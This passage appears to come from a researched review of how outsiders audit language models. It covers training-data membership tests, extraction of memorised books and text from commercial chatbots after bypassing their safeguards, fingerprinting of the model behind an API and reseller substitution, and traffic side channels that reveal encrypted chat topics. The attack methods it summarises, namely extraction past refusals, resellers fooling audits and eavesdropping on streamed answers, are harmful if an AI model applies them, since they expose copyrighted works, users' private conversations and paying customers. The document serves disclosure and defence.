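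The experiment by Banaei and colleagues comes closest to a reply. It shows that someone who can retrain the model can measure the false-positive rate directly, and that the copy need not be exact. A reference model trained on the same data in a different random order kept 92% of the perfect reference's advantage over guessing. But a tester who could assemble the same data could usually search it for the document instead. The experiment also supports Zhang and colleagues' central point. The model assigned higher probability to scientific papers it had never seen because it had trained on similar papers, and this side effect (0.042 per token) was larger than the effect of membership itself (0.023). Pooling more documents does not remove such a bias.

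The argument still applies in civil courts, which ask only what is more likely than not. A court can weigh evidence with a known error rate of 10%, but Zhang and colleagues say that the error rate here is unknown, so the developer can always offer another explanation. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had already imagined such a trial in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. Their auditor tells a judge that a company used sensitive data, and the company replies by showing that the test also flags records that closely resemble the disputed ones but that it never used.

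Owners can avoid the problem by planning ahead. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to each article, chosen from a billion possibilities. If a model never saw the number, there is no reason for it to prefer that number to any other, so the chance that the real one ranks among its k favourites out of N is at most

FPR ≤ k / N

A planted number that ranks in the top 1% is therefore evidence with a false-positive rate of 1%, and getting it doesn't require retraining a model. Researchers call such a string a canary. A statistical watermark in the text works on the same principle. Neither method helps owners whose books and articles developers have already collected, and a developer could filter out strings that look random. For existing work, Zhang and colleagues recommend getting the model to reproduce the text, which is stronger evidence.

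### From testing for a text to recovering it

*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) gives definitions that both lawyers and computer scientists now use. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately gets the model to produce such a copy, and regurgitation is when the model produces one, whether or not the user intended it.

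Successful extraction is stronger evidence that a model was trained on a text than membership inference is, because a long, distinctive passage is extremely unlikely to come out word for word by chance. A failed extraction shows very little, since the model may have memorised the text but refused to repeat it. An auditor also cannot use one test to predict the other, because Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well membership inference worked on it.

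The technique was a privacy attack before it became a tool in copyright cases. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues examined 1,800 candidate passages from GPT-2 and confirmed more than 600 as training text, including people's contact details (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining regurgitation*). Chatbots at first seemed to resist such methods because their developers had trained them to hold conversations rather than continue arbitrary text.

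Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in November 2023 that this training was easy to bypass. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes a simple request that made ChatGPT stop responding conversationally and emit training data at 150 times the normal rate. OpenAI had not published its training data, so the team checked the output against a large collection of text that developers were likely to have used, and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was a little over 4,000 characters.

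The results mattered for data subjects as well as publishers. Rijo describes a draft expert report for the Council of Europe that cites research in which extracting email signatures cost about $200. A model's hidden reasoning can also leak people's private data.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, went after much longer texts. They tested 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States, on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They measured how much of each book a model would reproduce after seeing only a short piece of the opening, and counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are the results of their best runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

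| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the run | Safeguards bypassed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, the last two of which are in the public domain. Most other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. As a check, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after the cut-off dates of all four models, and none of them could continue it.

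Ahmed and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because they used different settings for each model and mostly report the single run that recovered the most. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue past the first chapter. The team recovered more text when they worked harder and supplied more of the original. The figures are minimums for what each model had memorised. *Harry Potter* is close to the most favourable case for extraction, because people have copied and quoted it all over the internet.

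This also makes the extracted passages weaker evidence of where a developer got them. A single famous page might have come from a fan site or a review. So Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the recovered passages were in the training data, except for the four nearly complete books, where they claim the whole text was.

The team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI on September 9, 2025 and waited the customary 90 days. All but xAI acknowledged the report, according to the paper. By November 29, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's consumer app, though the team does not say its report was the reason. When the 90 days ended on December 9, the method still worked on some of the systems. The team published a full account of the method in January 2026 but released long outputs only for the two books in the public domain.

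This leak is harder to fix than the one through log probabilities and logit bias, because memorised text is spread through a model's weights. A provider can train the model to refuse, or filter its answers for known books, but both defences leave the text in the weights. Removing duplicates before training addresses the cause more directly, and Duan and colleagues found that it also weakens membership inference. But it doesn't help with a model already on sale.

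### Memorisation as evidence in court

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that more than 100 lawsuits pending in the United States claim that generative AI infringes copyright. (Lemley formerly represented AI companies in three of the cases the paper discusses, and Cooper is an author of both the book study and *The Files are in the Computer*.) Most of the suits concern training, but extraction has allowed plaintiffs to also argue that the model's answers are illegal copies and that the model itself is one.

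Lack of such evidence hurt the plaintiffs in the first big American cases. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in suits against Anthropic and Meta that training on books can be fair use, an exception to copyright. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges noted the plaintiffs had not convincingly shown that the models could reproduce their books.

European courts disagree about whether a trained model can itself be a copy of the works it was trained on. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics. OpenAI appealed. The same month, the English High Court decided that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.

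GEMA won again in Munich on July 31, 2026, this time against the music generator Suno, over songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5", as ntv reported in *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges heard about research on extracting training data and concluded that if someone can recover a song from a model, the model contains a copy of it. They compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music in an altered and slightly degraded form.

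The largest dispute over how to count memorised text is the group of American lawsuits by the *New York Times* and other news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. On September 4, 2026, the parties asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI's expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations that the company had to give the publishers and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%. Rijo reports that the publishers' experts found similar or lower rates for ordinary conversations, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

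The publishers' experts also tried to extract the text, as Ahmed and colleagues did. They sent more than 250 million prompts, some to models the public cannot use, and recovered parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, with an average of less than 4.4% of each. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works in dispute at 10.8 million. If the 2.6% refers to all of them, the experts could have recovered parts of more than a quarter of a million articles.

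The conversation logs show how often customers receive copied articles, which bears on whether ChatGPT replaces a newspaper subscription. Deliberate extraction gives a minimum for how much the model has stored. OpenAI relied on the log figures in its brief of October 23, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Matthew Sag, a law professor, supported this approach in his *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), arguing that the court should look at outputs under realistic conditions. By contrast, Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that memorisation happens during training, before any hostile user arrives, so an unusual request can reveal an existing copy rather than create one.

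Both views are reasonable because they address different questions. A rate from ordinary use is a fair measure of lost sales, but it doesn't reliably show what a model contains, particularly when the provider filters the model's answers. Judge Sidney Stein had not ruled by November 2.

No American court has yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it memorised. Lemley and Cooper expect judges to treat a model as a copy of a work only when the work is easy to extract, which they find unsatisfying as policy. A model's legal status would then depend partly on how well its provider blocks extraction. A provider could improve its legal position by adding a filter, without removing any memorised text, and the filter would make it harder for an author to find out whether the model contains her book.

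## Identifying which model an API serves

A customer who pays for a named model cannot directly check that the service is running it. Many companies host the same open models, such as Meta's Llama, and resellers offer access to closed ones such as GPT and Claude. Any of them could save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits. A host under heavy load may also, more innocently, divert requests to a less busy variant, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions. In either case, a researcher using the service could unknowingly publish results about the wrong model.

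Asking a model what it is works poorly as a check. Cai and colleagues found that the models they tested gave at most their family name and developer. The models answered questions about their size or compression correctly less than 5% of the time, and a short hidden prompt could usually make them give another model's name. Some models misidentify themselves even without such a prompt. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) report in *LLMmap* that the open model SOLAR-10.7B gave its name as GPT-3, and explain that developers often train such models on text generated by OpenAI's models. Auditors therefore rely on patterns in a model's answers that are harder for the model and its host to control.

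### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, ask whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a copy of the model that she trusts. She repeats each prompt several times, because models choose their words partly at random. She then compares the answers in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same token or character. If the API runs the reference model, its answers should resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other. The test measures the difference as

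D = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(a, a′)] − 2·E[k(r, a)]

where r and r′ are two reference answers to a prompt, a and a′ are two answers from the API, k counts the matching positions, and E is the average over pairs. D is zero when the distributions are identical, though it can also be zero for some that are not.

With a limited sample, D will rarely be exactly zero, even if the API serves the advertised model. To see how often chance alone produces a D as large as the real one, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recompute D each time. This lets her set the false alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%.

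With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that an open model had been quantised or watermarked. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but only about three quarters of swaps between some pairs of Llama models.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Each endpoint was one model offered by one company, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while all of Together AI's passed. Liang, a member of the team, co-founded Together AI. The team says it shared no results with the providers before publication.

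Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5-turbo did, but this does not show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Perplexity's answers appeared less varied than the reference answers, which a different randomness setting could also cause.

### Matching answers to a library of models

LLMmap tries to identify the model behind an application by asking up to eight questions and using a small neural network to compare the answers with those of known models. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers similarly whatever its settings. They trained the network on simulated applications with various hidden prompts, randomness settings and document-retrieval systems, then tested it on settings it had not encountered.

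The network identified the right model out of 42 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only three questions. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it often confused with a fine-tuned version of the same model. New models come out constantly, so the team also built a version that can add a model to its library without retraining. It recognised added models 81% of the time.

LLMmap picks the closest entry in its library, which may not contain the right model. Its separate check for unknown models was right about 82% of the time. Model equality testing needs no library, but it can only show that something differs, not which model the API is serving.

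### Audits of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used both methods on "shadow APIs", their term for unofficial services that resell closed models, often to customers in countries where the developers do not offer them. They found that 187 research papers had used 17 such services, and that 116 of those papers had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. They then tested eight models at each of three services. LLMmap identified a different model from the one advertised at 11 of the 24 endpoints, and at three more the answers were unusually far from those of the official model.

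These 11 failures do not prove 11 cases of fraud. At two services, LLMmap identified "GPT-5" as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the two endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics exam, a much smaller gap than one would expect from a model that size. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests. A mistaken identification seems at least as likely. The endpoints' answers were at distances of 20.9 and 23.5 from the GLM-4-9B entry, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 and its own entry, so GLM-4-9B may have been the closest entry without being a good match. The services could have been running a strong model that was not in the library, or GPT-5 with altered settings.

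Services could also pass the identity check and still perform badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the official fingerprint on all three services, but it answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers ran the real model but reduced its reasoning to save money.

Later audits use cheaper and more specialised tests. *KBF* uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, which that model answers the same way every time but other models often answer differently. Wrong answers are useful too, because the test measures whether an endpoint agrees with the official model. *KBF* flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reselling platforms, and six of those seven were sold as Claude.

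*KBF* also compared price tiers at seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices. It flagged the cheaper tier at five of them and the more expensive tier at one. Zhang and colleagues found no link between price and lost accuracy, but they compared different models across different services. Paying more to the same reseller may therefore help, even if a high price is no guarantee in general.

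Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, need only five multiple-choice questions, each asked 50 times. Models have persistent preferences among options that are equally good, so the share of answers going to each option serves as a fingerprint. The team tested 16 recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in all 240 combinations of claimed and actual model. For the four models they examined most closely, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time, at a cost of between 0.3 and 4.8 cents per audit. (Collecting the reference answers costs up to another dollar per model, but only once.)

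### False alarms when the model is genuine

Resellers and application developers often add a hidden prompt, change the randomness setting or supply extra documents. These changes alter the model's answers, even though it is still the model the customer paid for. *KBF* tested four identification methods on five models under six combinations of such changes. One was IRIS, a method from *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) that looks for biases in supposedly random output.

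| Method | Genuine models wrongly flagged | Substitutions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| IRIS | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| KBF | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

KBF's own designers ran this comparison, under conditions they had built their method to withstand. The comparison is also a little unfair to model equality testing, which is meant to detect any change in the distribution of answers. A customer who wanted the bare model might be glad to learn about a hidden prompt, but she could not use the result to accuse the reseller of swapping the model.

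Zhang and colleagues tested LLMmap on endpoints they had set up themselves, where it had a false-alarm rate of only 3% and missed 5% of substitutions. The gap between 3% and 63% matters a great deal to an honest reseller. If one endpoint in ten is fraudulent, 78% of the endpoints LLMmap flags would be fraudulent at Zhang's error rates, compared with only about 12% at the rates in the table.

Miao's test has the same problem. When the team made changes they considered minor, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of the time. But instructions about answer style or format made DeepSeek Flash fail almost every audit, and GPT-6 Sol failed every audit under larger changes. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of black-box test cannot by itself distinguish a substituted model from a hidden prompt, a retrieval system or some other change to the service.

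In its designers' own tests, IRIS flagged a small change in randomness 8% of the time, a change in the same model's reasoning effort 61% of the time, and a different model 78% of the time. The model's name was still right when its reasoning effort had changed, but if Zhang's guess about Gemini is correct, a customer would want to know about a cut in reasoning effort.

Official updates cause a further difficulty. If a developer updates its model and a reseller is slow to follow, an honest old version may look like a fake, so auditors have to keep their reference answers current. They can also turn this to their advantage by using an API's own earlier answers as the reference, as Gao and colleagues propose, to find out whether the model has changed. (Log probability tracking does the same job where the API still returns the scores.)

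For closed models, the reference is normally the developer's own API. An outsider can check whether a reseller serves the same model as OpenAI's API, but has no independent copy to check OpenAI's API against. Comparing its answers over time would reveal a change, but not whether the model was ever the one advertised.

### Providers that try to pass the test

A dishonest provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also use a substitute model for only some of its traffic. Cai and colleagues found that model equality testing did no better than chance when a provider replaced 20% of answers with those of a quantised copy.

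KBF generates new questions that look like ordinary requests, to make its audits harder for resellers to recognise. In simulations, a two-round version of the test had a 95% chance of detecting a reseller once it diverted between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the models involved. Substitutes of similar quality were harder to detect, with thresholds between 22% and 55%. The simulations assumed that the reseller diverted requests at random. Miao and colleagues leave the problem of resellers that recognise audit questions to future work.

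Quantised copies are hard to detect even when the provider makes no effort to hide them. Cai's team trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, and they were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In earlier research, the same setup had reached about 98% accuracy for entirely different models. Ordinary benchmarks were little better at detecting quantisation, with Llama-3-70B scoring 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its quantised copy scoring 77.8%. A customer might reasonably not care about a difference that small, but quantising the 8-billion-parameter version lowered its score on a mathematics test from 20% to 15%.

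Cai and colleagues consider log probabilities the strongest evidence available from software, but the auditor needs a copy of the model's weights and an API that returns log probabilities. Even then, the same model gives slightly different values on different hardware.

They see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider what code and weights they are running. In their test on a small Llama model, this reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was handling 64 requests at once, although users waited 16% longer for the first token. The customer would have to trust the chip maker instead of the provider. The main obstacle is that providers have to install the system themselves, and a reseller that profits from substitution has an incentive not to. Honest providers could still use it to prove that they serve the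 model they advertise.

### What an intruder learns from the model's name

Pasquini and colleagues present LLMmap as a security testing tool and name it after Nmap, a program that security testers use to scan networks. Attackers usually begin by finding out what software a target runs, because different versions have different known flaws. Language models also differ in their known flaws, and an attacker who has identified the model behind a customer-service chatbot can also experiment on that model elsewhere without the chatbot's owner noticing.

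Application owners can do little to prevent identification. Pasquini and colleagues cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half by disguising the answers to the two most revealing kinds of question, but accuracy recovered when they switched to other kinds. LLMmap could even identify models from randomly chosen everyday requests if there were enough of them, and an application can't refuse those and remain useful.

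How much fingerprinting helps an attacker depends on whether the model's name was secret. Many companies announce which model they use, and resellers have to advertise it, so fingerprinting reveals at most the exact version. It reveals more when a company sells a chatbot under its own brand and keeps the supplier confidential, though the attacker still has to find a weakness that works. The catalogue by Kiribuchi and colleagues does not include model identification among its eleven types of attack, which fits the view that it is a preparatory step and does little harm alone. Customers, meanwhile, can use a correct identification to establish whether they got what they paid for. The balance favours publishing methods like LLMmap, since an application that relies on hiding its model's name is not very safe even without them.

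The researchers made different choices about what to disclose. Pasquini and colleagues released their code, but tested only applications they had built and asked others to get permission before testing anyone else's. *KBF* kept the reselling platforms anonymous. Gao and colleagues named the companies they audited. Zhang and colleagues also named the services, and informed the official model providers and the researchers who had relied on the resellers. They did not contact the resellers during the audit, because a warned reseller might have changed what it was serving.

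### Fingerprints as evidence of ownership

Developers also use fingerprints to argue that somebody else's model derives from theirs. Pasquini and colleagues describe one method, by Xu and colleagues, in which the owner gives a model extra training before release so that it answers certain secret questions in a distinctive way. If a suspect model answers them the same way, the owner has evidence that it is a copy. Chain & Hash, by Russinovich and Salem, also trains recognisable responses into the model, and uses hashing, a cryptographic technique, to verify the owner's claim.

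Other methods look for naturally occurring similarities between models. *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), a survey, gives the example of ProFLingo, which identifies models from their responses to specially generated questions. Because it doesn't require changing the original model, an owner can use it for a model that has already been released.

A planted mark can be much stronger evidence than a natural resemblance, because an owner who picked the secret response at random can calculate how unlikely an unrelated model is to produce it. Canaries are strong evidence in disputes over training data for the same reason. With a natural resemblance, the owner has to estimate how often unrelated models are that similar, which is hard because modern models are not very independent of each other. For example, SOLAR-10.7B called itself GPT-3 but was not a copy of it. Gao and colleagues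 found that models from the same family gave more similar answers than models of the same size, which they attribute to training data. A resemblance can therefore mean that the suspect is a modified copy, with weights taken from the other model, but it can also arise because one model trained on the other's outputs or because both trained on similar data.

Comparing models for resemblance can also miss a copy. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 derived models to their parent models. LLMmap ranked the correct parent first in 5 cases and among the top three in 11. Its AUC for separating true parents from other models was about 0.70. LLMmap's designers built it to recognise specific versions rather than trace ancestry, so better tools may exist, but a developer who took this result to court would have a weak case.

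An owner has to plant marks before releasing the model, and a copier's further training might weaken them. Someone could also falsely claim to own a model, for instance by choosing the "secret" questions after seeing how the suspect model answers them. Miao and colleagues cite a method designed to resist false claims. An owner can make her case more convincing by giving a third party the questions and expected responses before the dispute begins, and by showing that unrelated models respond differently.

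## Timing, caches and encrypted traffic

Tests of a model's identity usually depend on reading its answers. An eavesdropper on someone else's encrypted conversation with a chatbot can't read them, and sees only each message's size and arrival time. McDonald and Bar Or stress that this is not a flaw in the cryptography. Size and timing matter here because of how chatbots send their answers.

### Why a streamed answer gives itself away

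A service that streams its answer token by token gives an eavesdropper hundreds of measurements that vary with the text, whereas an answer sent in one piece would reveal little more than its total length and how long it took. McDonald explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2025) that a token usually has between one and seven characters, with an average of about four and a half in English. In an example from Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* (2024), the message carrying the token "Port" was 95 bytes long and the next one, carrying "ug", was 93 because its token was two letters shorter.

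Many different sentences can fit the same list of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, point out that if a sentence is missing a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, English offers nearly 800,000 ways to fill the gaps. To narrow the possibilities, they trained a language model to reconstruct text from token lengths and to use its guess at each sentence as context for the next. Since chatbots reuse stock phrases, they trained it on answers from GPT-4, the model whose answers they were trying to recover.

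On 10,000 test answers, the model got the topic of the opening segment right 53% of the time and reconstructed 27% of the openings almost exactly. The success rate for whole responses was 38%, although the abstract presents the figures for openings as shares of whole responses. The 53% rate for openings fell to 28% on topics missing from the training data, and to 5% for a model trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers. On captured traffic from OpenAI and Microsoft services, the rate for openings ranged from 18% to 53% and was lowest for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

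Weiss and colleagues defined success loosely. A guess counted if another model gave it a similarity score above 0.5, a threshold they based on a survey of 100 people. One guess that passed was about alcohol harming sleep, when the real answer was about alcohol harming the liver. Cloudflare pointed out that an eavesdropper also can't check which guesses are right. When its engineers ran the attack on other prompts and models, the accuracy "varied immensely", though they still considered the risk worth fixing.

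Weiss and colleagues notified the companies on February 1, 2024. Most acknowledged the problem and fixed it within a month, and OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid the team bounties. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks. The team went public on March 14. Cloudflare added a string of random length to each streamed message, for models it hosted and for other providers' models that customers reached through its gateway. Padding and grouping tokens have since made the original attack ineffective, according to *SkillWatermark* (2026), a study of traffic from AI agents.

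### Speed-ups that depend on the text

Hiding the length of each token still leaves the speed at which the model produces it visible. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) showed that some popular ways of making models faster leak information through this timing. These newer methods do less computation on the easy parts of a text, so the pace of an answer depends on what it says, unlike older methods such as lower-precision arithmetic, which speed up every answer equally.

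The best known of these is speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, then continues from there. Predictable passages therefore arrive in bursts of several tokens, and surprising ones more slowly.

On open-source systems, Carlini and Nasr could identify the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding, with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could only distinguish between specific messages or tell which language the user was writing in. They informed OpenAI in January 2024 and Anthropic in April.

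*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger signal in message sizes. When the large model accepts a draft, the server may send several tokens in one message, so the sizes reveal where the drafts succeeded. The team recorded the pattern for each of 50 medical questions, then tried to identify which one a patient had asked. Across four kinds of speculative decoding, they were right 78% to 100% of the time when the answers had little randomness and 24% to 99.6% of the time when they had more, compared with 2% for guessing. Message sizes also worked better than timing on a remote server, where timing alone gave at most 14% accuracy and fell to 6% under simulated heavy load.

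These results assume that the eavesdropper already has a list of the 50 possible questions. When Wei and colleagues reworded the questions, the best accuracy was between 19% and 40%, depending on the type of speculative decoding. When they trained the attack on a list of common diseases, without the patients' questions, the eavesdropper named a disease with similar symptoms 23% to 36% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. All the tests used fairly small open models on the team's own servers, so they show that the leak exists but don't measure how badly it affects any commercial service.

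One type of speculative decoding drafts text by looking up phrases in a store of earlier conversations, so a customer who noticed which drafts succeeded could work out what was in the store. If a company filled the store with its users' chats, this would leak what other users had written.

### Whisper Leak and the search for a rare conversation

Weiss's team tried to recover what a chatbot had said. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, tried the easier task of detecting whether a conversation was about a particular topic, which might be all a government looking for dissidents needs.

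The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, keeping 20 for testing, and compared them with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They sent the questions to 28 models from 11 companies, recorded the sizes and timing of the encrypted answers, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. Each classifier's score combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering) across different detection rates. A perfect score is 100%, and guessing gives about 50%. In the results table, the best classifier scored 98% or more for 13 models, though the text gives the number as 17. Message sizes alone were usually enough to tell the two groups apart.

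The leak was smaller for some models. Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%, and Amazon's Nova models between 71% and 78%. Grouping tokens may explain Google's results, since Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time, but it can't explain Amazon's, because Nova Pro sent tokens one by one.

The test set was nearly balanced, but very few conversations on a real network are about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. At that ratio, precision depends almost entirely on false alarms, for the same reason as in membership tests. The projected precision was 100% for 17 of the models when the classifier was set to catch 20% of the target conversations, and still 100% for eight when it caught half.

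That 100% precision probably comes from a test with only about 2,340 unrelated conversations, far fewer than the 10,000 in the projection. When the classifiers were set to catch half the target conversations, four other models had a precision of exactly 10.5%, which is what a single false alarm among about 2,340 would produce. "100%" therefore means that none of the unrelated conversations in the test caused a false alarm, and a true rate of one in 10,000 would most likely have gone unnoticed. If an observer watched 10 million unrelated conversations and 1,000 about money laundering, a classifier with that false alarm rate that catches 20% of its targets would correctly flag 200 conversations and wrongly flag 1,000, so five out of six flags would be wrong. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement that the precision figures are projections, limited by the amount and variety of the data.

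An observer could still find such a classifier useful. In this example, a flagged conversation is about 1,700 times as likely to concern money laundering as one picked at random. A police force could use the flags to decide whom to watch more closely, and a government willing to harass innocent people might act on the flags without checking them.

McDonald and Bar Or consider their results a lower bound, because the classifiers improved with more training data and a real observer could follow one person through many conversations. They also say that factors such as network noise and more varied traffic might make the attack less effective in practice. They tested only one topic, and random Quora questions are probably easier to distinguish from it than questions on a related subject, such as tax evasion, would be. In its announcement, Microsoft extends the finding to political dissent, which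 is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Who fixed the leak

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025. They say they contacted 28 providers, but the models they tested came from only 11 companies, so they either contacted others too or counted models as providers. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, and Mistral did in September. Microsoft, which rated the risk as moderate, fixed it in October for the models it hosts on Azure. Several other providers declined to make changes, and several more never answered despite repeated follow-ups.

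McDonald and Bar Or published the paper and its code in November 2025, after giving willing providers time to install their fixes. They collected all the results for the 28 models before those fixes, so the scores do not describe the services as they are now. The paper does not name the providers that declined or did not respond, which makes it hard for users to follow Microsoft's advice to prefer providers that have protected themselves.

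Microsoft also suggests using a VPN, turning off streaming, and avoiding very sensitive topics on untrusted networks. Turning off streaming is the most direct remedy because it removes the sequence of sizes and delays. A VPN is less certain to help. It prevents others on the local network from seeing which service someone is using, but Carlini and Nasr cite a long line of research showing that the websites people visit through VPNs can be identified from the same kind of traces.

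### What padding and delay cost

OpenAI's fix, much like Cloudflare's, was to add random characters to its streamed messages. Microsoft copied the approach, and Mistral uses a similar one. OpenAI's documentation describes the extra data as a small overhead, and developers who trust the network can switch it off to save bandwidth.

McDonald and Bar Or tested this defence and two others on GPT-4o mini, which was both very vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

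| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Some extra bandwidth |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Adding decoy messages | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Random padding blurs the size of each token but not its timing, and over a long answer the random amounts partly average out. The classifier still scores 92.9% with padding, but a classifier that scores high on balanced data can be nearly useless for finding rare conversations. In the original results, it scored 93.4% on the Azure version of GPT-4o mini, yet its projected precision was only 2.3% when it caught a tenth of the target conversations. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, which is reasonable for current methods, though McDonald and Bar Or warn that better ones could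 change that.

Complete protection requires sending much more data. Wei and colleagues reduced their attack's accuracy to the level of guessing by padding every message to the same large size, which multiplied the text data in each message by 230. Total traffic would grow by a smaller factor, because each message also carries other data. Random padding cut the attack's accuracy by about 70% and multiplied the text data by up to 8.7. Sending tokens in groups added no data but made users wait longer between pieces of text. When the team grouped the output of 20 steps, they could still identify the question 52% of the time against the most revealing type of speculative decoding.

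A provider's own padding may not protect people who use its model through another company's app. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways to deploy a chatbot and found full defences in only one. Large companies padded their traffic, but most smaller developers could not easily do so because it meant changing the streaming software they relied on. The team used language models to reconstruct conversations from the remaining traces and recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each. They tested medical and legal applications, where answers follow fairly predictable patterns, and assumed the eavesdropper could use the same application to collect examples.

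### Traffic analysis as an audit

Traffic analysis has fewer legitimate uses than the other techniques. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted interactions and used them to identify which of ten models was running, with 97.7% accuracy. They also identified which of six types of request was being made, such as coding or summarising, with 77% accuracy. The models were all small open ones, and the classifier always chose from a list that included the right answer. A customer who wants to know which model she is paying for has better tests, because she can read its answers. Most people who would need to identify a model from encrypted traffic don't have permission to monitor it.

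Employers are a possible exception. A company may want to know whether its staff are running AI agents it has not approved, and its network already carries the traffic. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers traffic analysis for this purpose and finds several problems. The company would have to train a classifier for each agent and provider, and the result would be only a probability that did not identify the person or program responsible. The analysis could also reveal what employees were talking about, which a tool for enforcing company policy should not do.

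An auditor can record her own conversations to check whether the provider pads them as a defence, so she doesn't need to watch other people's traffic.

### How response times reveal a shared cache

Prompt caches are the clearest case for auditing a side channel. When customers share a cache, a fast response can reveal to one customer what another recently sent. In 2024, some providers did not say whether they cached prompts, and others did not say who shared the cache.

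*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* treats this as a question for a statistical test. Gu and colleagues compared two sets of response times, using accounts they controlled. In the first set, an earlier request from an account in a different organisation could have made the response faster, but only if the two shared a cache. In the second, no earlier request could have helped. If there is no shared cache, the two sets should look alike apart from random variation. The test measures the largest gap between them,

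D = max over t of [F₁(t) − F₀(t)]

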